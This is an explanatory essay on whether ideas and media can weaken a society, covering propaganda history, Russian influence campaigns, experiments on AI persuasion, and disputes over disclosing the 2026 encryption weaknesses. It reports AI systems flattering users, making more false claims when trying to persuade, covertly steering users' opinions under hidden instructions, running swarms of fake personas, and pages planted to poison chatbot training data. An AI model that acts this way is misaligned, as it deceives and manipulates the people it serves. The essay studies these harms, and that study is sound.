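| Sameness | Users get similar answers to open-ended requests | AI-assisted science covers fewer topics, but AI may not be the cause | A whole public making the same mistake |
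| Flattery | People are more certain of being right after a flattering reply than after a frank one | Nothing yet | Disputes that are harder to settle because both sides used a chatbot |
| Less practice | Students with unrestricted ChatGPT learn less mathematics | Programmers ask fewer questions in public | The collapse of general knowledge |
| Accuracy | People learn about as much from chatbots as from web searches | Nothing yet | A public that comes to agree on the facts |

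Researchers could fill some of the gaps with fairly inexpensive experiments. They could give both sides of a dispute a flattering chatbot, a frank one or none, and compare how many pairs reach an agreement. They could also ask juries of volunteers to answer factual questions, with members sharing one chatbot in some juries and using different ones in others. If sharing a chatbot harms group judgment, the juries that share one should do worse even when their members are equally accurate on average.

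### The case for optimism

Some writers expect chatbots to repair damage that they think social media has done. The economics writer Noah Smith has suggested that AI could become a "digital Cronkite", after Walter Cronkite, the newsreader whom much of America watched in the 1960s and 1970s. In the *Financial Times*, John Burn-Murdoch made a similar argument that language models "elevate expert consensus and moderate views", as From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) quotes it. The philosopher Dan Williams also thinks that chatbots may serve public debate better than social media does, according to Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

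A person talking to a chatbot has no audience, so they gain nothing by posing as angry or loyal to their side. The chatbot can also answer their particular doubts, which a newspaper article can't do. Google puts AI-generated answers at the top of its search results, as The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out, so even people who never open a chatbot may see similar answers.

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the psychologists Brady and Finkel say they hope the optimists are right but expect the opposite. One reason for doubt is flattery. If chatbots tell people what they want to hear, left-wing and right-wing users won't end up with the same facts. But Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, which often have no agreed answer, and chatbots may flatter less when someone asks about vaccines or inflation. A direct test would be to ask chatbots the same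 factual questions on behalf of users with opposite views and compare the answers.

Competition between chatbot companies could make collective reasoning better or worse. One reader of Noahpinion, Smith's blog, was reassured that many people pay for chatbots and can easily switch to another, which gives companies a reason not to annoy them. But disagreement can annoy customers too, so if people prefer flattery as much as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, competition could push companies to make chatbots that flatter them.

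Matthews accepts in *Pro-social media* that Americans shared more of a common reality in Cronkite's time, and that this gave weight to his criticism of the Vietnam War. But such criticism was rare, and television news usually made it hard to challenge the dominant view. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against racial segregation on buses. A public that agrees on the facts can act together more easily, but may take longer to notice what its shared source has left out.

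A company that learns of an error in its chatbot's answers can correct it for every user at once, which nobody can do with a rumor on social media. After the complaints about voting advice, for example, Anthropic said it had updated Claude's default instructions. But someone has to notice the error first. Millions of people heard Cronkite's mistakes, and any of them could complain. Other programmers can see and correct a wrong answer on Stack Overflow. When a chatbot gives someone the wrong registration deadline, usually only that person sees the answer, and they don't know the right date.

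## Can an adversary weaken a society with ideas or media?

Radio propaganda contributed to the killing in Rwanda in 1994 and to the persecution of Jews in Nazi Germany. In both countries the broadcasters had powerful backers and an audience that partly shared their hatred. There is less evidence that foreign campaigns work. The two main studies of the fake accounts that Russia ran on Twitter found no sign that they changed Americans' political views. Chatbots are much more persuasive, at least when people are willing to discuss politics with them, but most of the effect fades within months.

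### What an attacker needs

To use a medium as a weapon, an attacker must get the material to enough people, and the material must affect them. The effect must last until it matters, and the attacker needs some way to protect its own side from it.

Reach, effect and persistence multiply, so weakness in any one of them can make a campaign fail. Suppose an attacker gets 1% of a country's voters to have a conversation that moves their opinions by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and 15% of that change remains ten months later. The average voter's opinion moves by 0.13 points at first, but only about 0.02 points of that remains ten months later. The effect and persistence figures are close to those from a large recent experiment with AI. The reach figure is invented, and reach is usually what researchers know least about.

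A government that censors its own internet can keep an influence campaign away from its citizens more easily than a democracy can. This difference is part of the fear behind the American law on TikTok. But censorship also harms the country that uses it, because it stops citizens from pointing out their government's mistakes.

Military writers call such efforts "cognitive warfare". NATO defines it as the fight for "cognitive superiority", according to *Cognitive Warfare*, a report by the alliance's chief scientist. The fight consists of "deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities" meant to gain, maintain and protect a "cognitive advantage". Older psychological operations have chosen audiences and specific objectives. According to the report, cognitive warfare may have neither, and the attacker may not know how people's behavior will change. Admiral Pierre Vandier, one of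 NATO's top commanders, calls it "the defining security challenge of our time" (quoted in Krewson, 2025, *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*).

This definition is too broad to test. It would cover a course that teaches officers to make better decisions, and an operation with no specific aim can hardly fail. A more useful question is whether a particular campaign changed what people believed or did.

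### Radio in Rwanda and Germany

The Rwandan station RTLM, which Hutu extremists founded in 1993, encouraged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. In 2014 the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated its effect on the genocide. Hills block radio signals in parts of Rwanda, so he compared villages with good and bad reception, using later prosecutions to measure how many people in each had taken part. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the violence, to the station. Much of the militia violence it caused was in villages near those with good reception, so a study that looked only at listeners would have missed it.

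The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide. He pointed out that the station had limited range and that the violence had begun in many places before the most inflammatory broadcasts. The perpetrators he interviewed mostly said other men had recruited them face to face. Straus accepted that the radio had some effect, for example by encouraging extremists and helping them coordinate.

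The two findings are closer than they appear, because if the radio caused a tenth of the violence, other things caused the rest. Each method also has a weakness. Perpetrators may not know or admit what influenced them, and villages with good reception may have differed from the others in ways Yanagizawa-Drott could not measure.

It is also unclear how much the broadcasts changed anyone's beliefs about the Tutsi. They may have worked partly by showing that people in power wanted the killing and would not punish it. In that case they would have been close to orders, which Bostrom excludes from his definition of an information hazard.

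Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared areas of Germany with better and worse radio reception before and after the Nazis took power. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government broadcast political news that favored it on the radio, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and his party took over the radio. By the election that March, the effect had reversed. Radio propaganda later helped the party recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

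The effect depended on what listeners already thought. Nazi radio worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and it reduced support for the Nazi message where antisemitism had historically been weak. An attacker who wants everyone to accept a particular belief would count that as a failure, but pushing two groups in opposite directions might be enough if the aim is only to divide a country.

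Neither case closely resembles an attack from abroad. The Nazis controlled German radio, and RTLM had allies in the Rwandan government and army. A foreign campaign usually has to compete with everything else people read and hear.

### The Soviet story about AIDS

In July 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper with Soviet ties, printed an anonymous letter claiming that the American military had created the AIDS virus. A Soviet weekly took up the story in 1985, and an East German biophysicist later made it look scientific. The historian Thomas Boghardt reports that by 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries and 30 languages.

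Its effect is much harder to judge. In a 1992 survey, 15% of Americans thought it definitely or probably true that a government laboratory had created the virus on purpose. But many of them may never have heard the Soviet version. Similar rumors arose within the United States, and Black Americans in particular had reason to believe them. In the Tuskegee study, which ended in 1972, government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

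People still believed the story after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Even correcting a false claim may not fully undo its effects. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a review of research, describes experiments on what the political scientist Emily Thorson calls "belief echoes", in which people's attitudes could still reflect a false claim after they had recognized that it was false.

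The campaign also hurt the Soviet Union. By 1987 the country had AIDS cases of its own and wanted to work with American scientists. The United States objected to the campaign, and Soviet scientists publicly disowned the story. By then it was circulating in dozens of countries, and the people who had started it could not undo its spread.

### Russia's accounts in the 2016 election

During the 2016 American election, a Russian organization called the Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected eight months of posts from the accounts those users followed. From this they estimated that about 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds.

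Participants' feeds contained far more political material from other sources than from the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Exposure to the Russian posts was also concentrated, with 1% of participants accounting for 70% of it. The typical participant had none in their feed in a given week. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, and most of these Republicans were probably going to vote for Donald Trump anyway.

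Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between these posts and changes in people's views on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. Their best estimate is that the posts reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

A rough calculation suggests that even the top of this range would not have decided the election. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a 0.78-point change among them is about 0.16 points among all voters. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would change by about 0.33 points. Hillary Clinton's easiest path to victory was to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points. The calculation assumes that Twitter users vote at the same rate as other people,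 that the effect was similar in every state, and that it did not spread beyond Twitter.

The evidence on attitudes is less conclusive than the vote figures. For nearly every measure, Eady and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but smaller effects can still matter. Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed moved some users' opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, a change that Eady and colleagues could easily have missed. Their study also included very few people with heavy exposure, since 1% of 1,496 is only 15 people. Exposure to the Russian posts wasn't random either, so people who had more of them in their feeds may have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect.

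*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) had reached a similar conclusion from data on Twitter users in late 2017. It found no evidence that interacting with the Russian accounts substantially affected six measures of political attitudes and behavior. It suggests that the accounts mostly reached people who were already highly polarized. However, the study covered only one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

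One result that isn't null comes from a working paper described in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. It found that people contacted by the agency's automated accounts changed how often they tweeted and in what tone, though its researchers call the finding correlational.

None of this work covers the whole Russian operation. Eady and colleagues note that they did not study other platforms or the hacking that exposed damaging material about politicians. Christopher Bail says in PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization* (2019) that his team did not test whether the accounts affected public trust or the news. If a newspaper reports a fake account's claim, the claim also reaches people who have never used Twitter.

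### How persuasive chatbots are

The Russian agency had to pay people to write its posts, and most of its audience only scrolled past them. A chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each person, at little cost. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. For two of the models, conversations changed people's opinions 41% and 52% more than a short persuasive message written by the same model.

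The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to give facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. In general, the more claims a model made that could be checked, the more persuasive it was.

More of these claims were also false when the models were most persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing. A model seems to run out of true claims when it makes a great many.

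This finding is more relevant to collective reasoning than the changes in opinion are. Someone may change their mind about a policy for good reasons, but if they also acquire several false beliefs, they will be worse at judging the next policy too.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The experiments involved 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, spent hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

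| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

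People were bad at noticing false claims. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt it had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Most of the persuasion wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the newer experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was the AI's effect on donations. An attacker would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep contacting them.

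### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political issue, and in the newer ones a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people do this outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that could try to persuade people only when an opportunity arose.

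Researchers built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four normal weeks, the chatbot began secretly challenging some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

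| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The estimated covert effect on support is small and imprecise, and the true figure could be zero or nearly 4 points. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the covert group had encountered basic income, although Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to. They added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% still never encountered it. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

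Timing may explain part of the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert mention in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 standard deviations within a year, not far above the overall covert result. This comparison is rough because the topics and countries differ, but it suggests that neither method changes opinions much in the long run.

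Another test in the same project gives more reason for concern. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favorably to some participants. Those participants' attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden bias therefore seems to matter more when people already want to discuss the subject. But few conversations are about politics. In one week in September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

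Participants in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this could lose customers. A government that cared more about influence than profit might accept the loss, but it would first need control of a chatbot that many people in the rival country use. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they note that training a model to persuade might have a larger effect.

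### Invented crowds

An attacker could make it look as if everyone else already agrees with a view, instead of arguing for it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Bostrom, warn of this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, work toward a shared goal, adapt to how people respond and need little human supervision. Such accounts could create a false impression of broad agreement by posing as members of many different communities.

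This would undermine the independence that makes crowds accurate. Suppose that in Bostrom's story of drivers following each other to a festival, vandals drive the first two cars and deliberately take the wrong road. The third driver assumes they had honest hunches, so he follows them, and so does everyone behind him. The two vandals could mislead hundreds of sensible people this way, but they would mislead no one in fog, because the other drivers couldn't see the cars ahead.

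Real people are harder to mislead than these drivers, because they know some sources better than others and can check many claims for themselves. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank posts and what the platforms reward. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of such swarms already exist, but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. It distinguishes these swarms from simple botnets and from fake accounts that people direct with help from AI.

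Swarms could also harass journalists, academics or politicians until they withdrew from public life. This would silence critics without changing anyone's opinion, much as Haidt believes online attacks already do. Experiments on persuasion can't measure this kind of harm.

The campaigns that AI companies have caught so far rely heavily on older methods. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation, *The Record* reported. The Russians ran a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

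In both operations, the material that spread furthest had help from real people or real publications. The evidence is one-sided because OpenAI can only describe the operations it caught. Its report also measures how far claims spread, and an official denial of a story doesn't show how many people believed it.

### Pages written for chatbots

An attacker can also try to influence chatbots that other people run. The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites, publishes huge numbers of articles across many domains but has few human readers. Schroeder and colleagues think the articles are meant mainly to be collected by the software that gathers text for language models. If so, future models could learn from the network's false stories.

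Researchers disagree about how well this works. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. A team led by Maxim Alyukov of the University of Manchester ran its own test that year and found that only about 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites.

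The two tests used different questions. In some of its questions, NewsGuard deliberately led the chatbot toward the false claim or posed as a user who wanted help spreading it. Alyukov's team found that chatbots cited the network mainly when a question was so obscure that few reliable sources covered it. If so, ordinary users would rarely see the network's stories. In NPR's more recent test, chatbots also usually debunked foreign propaganda.

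Tests of this kind can't easily show whether a chatbot learned a false story in training or found it in a web search. The difference affects how long the harm lasts, because a company can quickly block a site from its chatbot's searches, but removing something a model has already learned is much harder. An attacker also has little control over who gets the false answer, so its own citizens may see it too.

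### Do minds have exploits?

Some writers on internet forums about AI go much further, arguing that the human mind evolved as a patchwork and so must have hidden flaws, like the security holes in software. Social media companies record how billions of people react to what they see. These writers say the companies could run automated experiments until they found combinations of posts that reliably steered people, and that governments could use the same data. One supposed example exploits people's concern for status. If only ridiculous people voice an idea, others may avoid even thinking about it.

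Parts of this are plausible. Bostrom makes a similar point about researchers who avoid topics that attract crackpots, and platforms do run experiments on their users. But a good software exploit gives an attacker reliable control of a machine, and none of the persuasion experiments showed anything close to that control over people. Even the AI that beat champion debaters persuaded fewer than half of the people who initially opposed its position.

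The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to testing the claim, because they tested several ways of making models more persuasive. One was to train a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which of several possible replies would change someone's mind the most.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Training a model with ten times more computing power | 1.6 |
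| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade, with open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving it personal information about the user | 0.4 |

If minds had flaws that were easy to find in data, the last three rows should show large gains. Personal information hardly helped. Automatically choosing replies made open models more persuasive, but it also led them to make more factual claims, which is an ordinary way to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of the methods they tried would move opinions by about 16 points, compared with 9 for the average version.

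These results don't refute the forum claim completely. A large platform has far more data than the researchers had and can influence people for years, through pictures and videos as well as text. Defenders can also say that anyone who found such a technique would keep it secret. But outsiders couldn't tell a secret success from no success, so the lack of public evidence doesn't support the claim. Advertisers and political campaigns also have strong reasons to look for such techniques, and the measured effects of political advertising are still small.

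Some material does bypass people's judgment. The flashing Japanese cartoon exploited a weakness in the brain, but it affected a small fraction of viewers and did not make them believe anything. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes an experiment with 233 students in which reading a fake news story changed how fast they tapped a finger. An unconscious effect like this is much weaker than control over what someone thinks.

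### Spreading distrust

An operation might succeed by making people doubt everything they read, even if it doesn't persuade them of any particular claim. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024) describes the alliance's adversaries as trying to undermine public trust and sow discord. The null results from 2016 don't contradict this, because neither study measured trust.

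Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked. They point out that speculation about Russian interference led many Americans to question whether Trump's victory was legitimate, and that this mistrust may have made others more willing to accept claims of fraud in 2020. Schroeder and colleagues similarly think that some attackers might welcome exposure. Once people know that fake accounts are common, they may also start to dismiss real people as bots.

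Some evidence suggests that alarm about disinformation does harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite an American study by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, who found that alarmist warnings about disinformation can reduce people's satisfaction with democracy. They also cite research linking feeling misinformed to lower compliance with COVID-19 guidelines. If alarm does have such effects, politicians and journalists who exaggerate a foreign campaign may cause some of the harm the attacker intended.

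This account of what attackers achieve is hard to test, though. If a hidden campaign succeeds because nobody noticed it, and an exposed one succeeds because people became suspicious, no campaign can fail. Americans also had many domestic reasons to distrust their institutions in 2016. To measure how much a foreign operation adds to this distrust, researchers could tell one group about a real campaign, tell a second group about the campaign and how little it achieved, and tell a third group nothing. They could then compare how much each group trusts the next election result.

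Distrust can also protect people. Suppose the drivers on the way to the festival hear that vandals are in some of the cars ahead, but can't tell which. If they all ignore the other cars, the average driver is less likely to arrive than when they could trust them. But the vandals can no longer send everyone the wrong way, and enough fans arrive for the festival to start. The damage would be greater if the drivers also stopped believing the organizers, who know where the festival is.

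## Should dangerous information or media be restricted?

The case for restricting information is strongest when the danger comes from a few specific facts, such as how to exploit a flaw in encryption, and when the people who know them can warn whoever needs to prepare. The case is much weaker for a social media platform, because nobody can say which facts to withhold and restricting the platform would take away something millions of people use. Even with technical findings, restrictions can hide mistakes or serve the interests of the people who impose them.

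### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom lists several responses to an information hazard besides ignoring it. People can put less effort into finding or spreading the information, like someone who skips film reviews to avoid spoilers. If the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, they can provide more of it. Sometimes a policy removes the problem. With public health care, for example, it does no harm if patients know more about their risks than an insurer does. For distractions and some biases, he suggests changing the format or context. He lists bans, censorship and secrecy only after these other options.

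Ideological hazards and distractions are the hazards most like the supposed harms of social media, and Bostrom suggests responding to them with more information or a different format. The experiment in which X users saw fewer hostile posts tested a change of format in this sense.

Suppression can also backfire, as it did when Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*. A post published by Nonlinear, an organization that helps start charitable projects, found that most coverage of such failures repeats the same ten or so examples. Successful suppression goes unreported, so we can't tell from these famous cases how often suppression fails.

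### Secrecy and openness

Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Kantrowitz argued that people who work with secrets get status and power from them, which helps explain why they think publication endangers the country. He admitted that scientists like himself, who build careers by publishing, have the opposite bias.

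Kantrowitz thought that in peacetime an open country would develop better military technology than a secretive one. Every ambitious project involves mistakes, and powerful people become attached to some of them for reasons of money or prestige. An outsider can attack such a mistake in a journal when the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the outsider never hears about. Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy gradually corrupts an organization, as people see colleagues use it to get ahead without consequences. He accepted that it can work in a short emergency, because the people who join a new wartime project bring better habits with them.

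Kantrowitz offers few examples. A forum post called *thoughts on the weapon of openness* objects that private companies develop products in secret without failing in the way he describes. A commenter on the post points out that the US National Security Agency (NSA) probably discovered an important code-breaking technique years before academics published it. The commenter also sees no sign that agencies of this kind became dramatically worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. A government can weigh secrecy case by case if the harm it does stays about the same over time, but should end it soon after the emergency if the harm keeps growing, as Kantrowitz believed. Nobody in the discussion had data that could settle whether the harm grows.

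Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry is itself a kind of information hazard, a norm hazard. Norms of seeking and reporting the truth are fragile, and people may stop respecting them if scholars make exceptions whenever it is convenient. An editor who withholds a virus genome for good reasons might make it easier for the next editor to withhold a study that embarrasses a sponsor.

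This is a reason to make few exceptions, but it hardly shows that we should make none. The exceptions that courts and drug trials make don't seem to have damaged respect for truth, and they have narrow limits that everyone knows in advance. An exception that officials invent during a crisis and won't explain seems more likely to do the damage Bostrom has in mind.

### When to withhold a technical finding

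In one procedure from Nonlinear's notes, the first step is to estimate how much effect the information could have. If the effect could be large, the next step is to estimate how likely other people are to discover the information soon anyway. If they probably will, it makes more sense to control what people do with the information than to try to keep it secret. Governments take this approach when they restrict nuclear materials.

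Suppose that attackers who know of a weakness have a 10% chance of a successful attack this year, or 5% if someone has warned the defenders. If nobody publishes the weakness, the attackers have a 60% chance of finding it themselves.

| Choice | Chance of a successful attack |
| --- | --- |
| Tell nobody | 6% |
| Publish everything | 5% |
| Tell only the defenders | 3% |

Complete secrecy is the worst choice here, because the attackers will probably find the weakness and the defenders won't be ready. If the attackers had only a 20% chance of finding it, secrecy would reduce the risk to 2%, and publication would be the worst choice. Telling only the defenders is best in both cases, as long as nobody leaks the information.

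Lewis and colleagues recommend something similar for biology. They want scientists to disclose findings in the way that most disadvantages people who would misuse them compared with people who would use them well. They also want scientists to consider the danger before starting the work. A dispute over bird flu shows how hard it can be to restrict findings afterward. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made the H5N1 virus spread between ferrets. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 found no practical way to give the details only to those who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March, and the journals published both papers that year.

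The same difficulty is more acute for companies that make DNA to order. They need to refuse dangerous sequences, but attackers could use a public list of those sequences to choose what to order. Nonlinear's notes describe a proposal from SecureDNA, a screening project, to check orders in a way that lets only the discoverer and perhaps a few experts learn that a sequence is considered dangerous.

According to the notes, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asks people not to try to think up new threats on the scale of a pandemic. One of the people who compiled the notes wonders whether this would leave large blind spots if everyone followed the advice except those who want to do harm. Most people would lose little by following it, since they have no defense to build and might accidentally reveal a dangerous idea.

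### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI made the discoveries separately while testing the models, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, which on December 2 urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. The weaknesses do not affect these newer methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

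They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, but revealed that the weaknesses exist and what people should do about them. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data but released the idea. This helps attackers, who now know that there is something to find in the mathematics of the older encryption methods. But nobody could replace the encryption on so many of the world's devices without telling the people who run them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

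The companies also had to decide when to speak. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that rumors had been spreading for about ten days before the government's announcement. She argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't necessarily break any encryption that people use. The announcement caused alarm and a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News. It also led Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption, as the warning was intended to do.

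Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published other findings, about a family of methods called lattice cryptography. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that the new attack in these findings would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use today. Publishing it therefore gave attackers little they could use soon, and let other researchers check it.

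The NSA seems to have asked for two separate restrictions, withholding a method and ceasing to look for one. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports the same request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but it cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

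Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, including closer work with security agencies, but not slower research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she has an interest in the matter, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. However, Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, makes much the same point about foreign AI companies.

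Whether a pause makes sense depends largely on how an adversary would get the results. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work. A pause would reduce that risk because there would be less to steal. If Chinese researchers would make the discoveries themselves, a pause mostly delays the warning to defenders. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. That favors Goldwasser's side, though a lag in general ability only roughly indicates a lag on a single problem.

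The NSA is considering going further, according to Reuters. It might require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and it might see significant findings first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks the government is right to make such decisions because national security depends so much on them.

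But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has an interest in seeing weaknesses before anyone else. Kantrowitz describes an earlier dispute in which the agency objected to a handful of mathematicians studying cryptography openly. It said their work might reveal to other countries that those countries' codes were insecure, or lead to codes that the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz replied that if such a small group could find what foreign governments' secret programs would miss, it could also find what the NSA had missed. In 2026 the agency did warn the public, and sooner than the companies expected, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply keeping the weaknesses for itself.

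### TikTok

In 2024, the United States passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app. The government justified the law on the grounds that China could use TikTok to collect data on its 170 million American users and secretly influence which videos they saw.

In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because of concerns about data collection. It concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not rely on the claim about secret influence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not relied on that claim. He wrote that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" since every newspaper chooses its stories without fully explaining how.

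The decision therefore gives little support to the idea that a government may restrict a medium because it makes people reason badly. The danger the Court accepted is closer to Bostrom's worry that a future Stalin could search old emails, which concerns what a system's owner can learn.

President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the TikTok law. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app, with Oracle among its main investors and ByteDance keeping just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The new ownership changes who can steer the feed, but doesn't prevent the feed from being steered. X had an American owner when its algorithm shifted some users' opinions in the 2023 experiment, and the TikTok law would not have applied to it.

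### Why a platform is not like a genome

The reasons for withholding an encryption attack mostly don't apply to a social media platform. The attack consists of a small set of facts, and its discoverers can withhold them while publishing almost everything else they know. If a feed harms public reasoning, it does so through millions of posts, most of them harmless on their own. Removing any one post would not prevent the harm, so a government that wanted to prevent it would have to close the platform or control what it shows.

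The benefits of social media are also much harder to separate from the harm. Few people need to know how to break an encryption method, and someone can tell them privately. But social media users get news, entertainment and contact with friends from the same feed that may make them angrier. People who left Facebook before the 2020 election knew less about current events, so closing it would reduce public knowledge in some ways too.

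Once organizations have replaced the weak encryption, the companies can publish their methods, and outsiders can judge whether the secrecy was justified. A government that closed a platform to protect people's reasoning would have no such end point. Officials could defend the ban whatever happened, by crediting it for any improvement in public debate or by asking for another ban if debate got worse.

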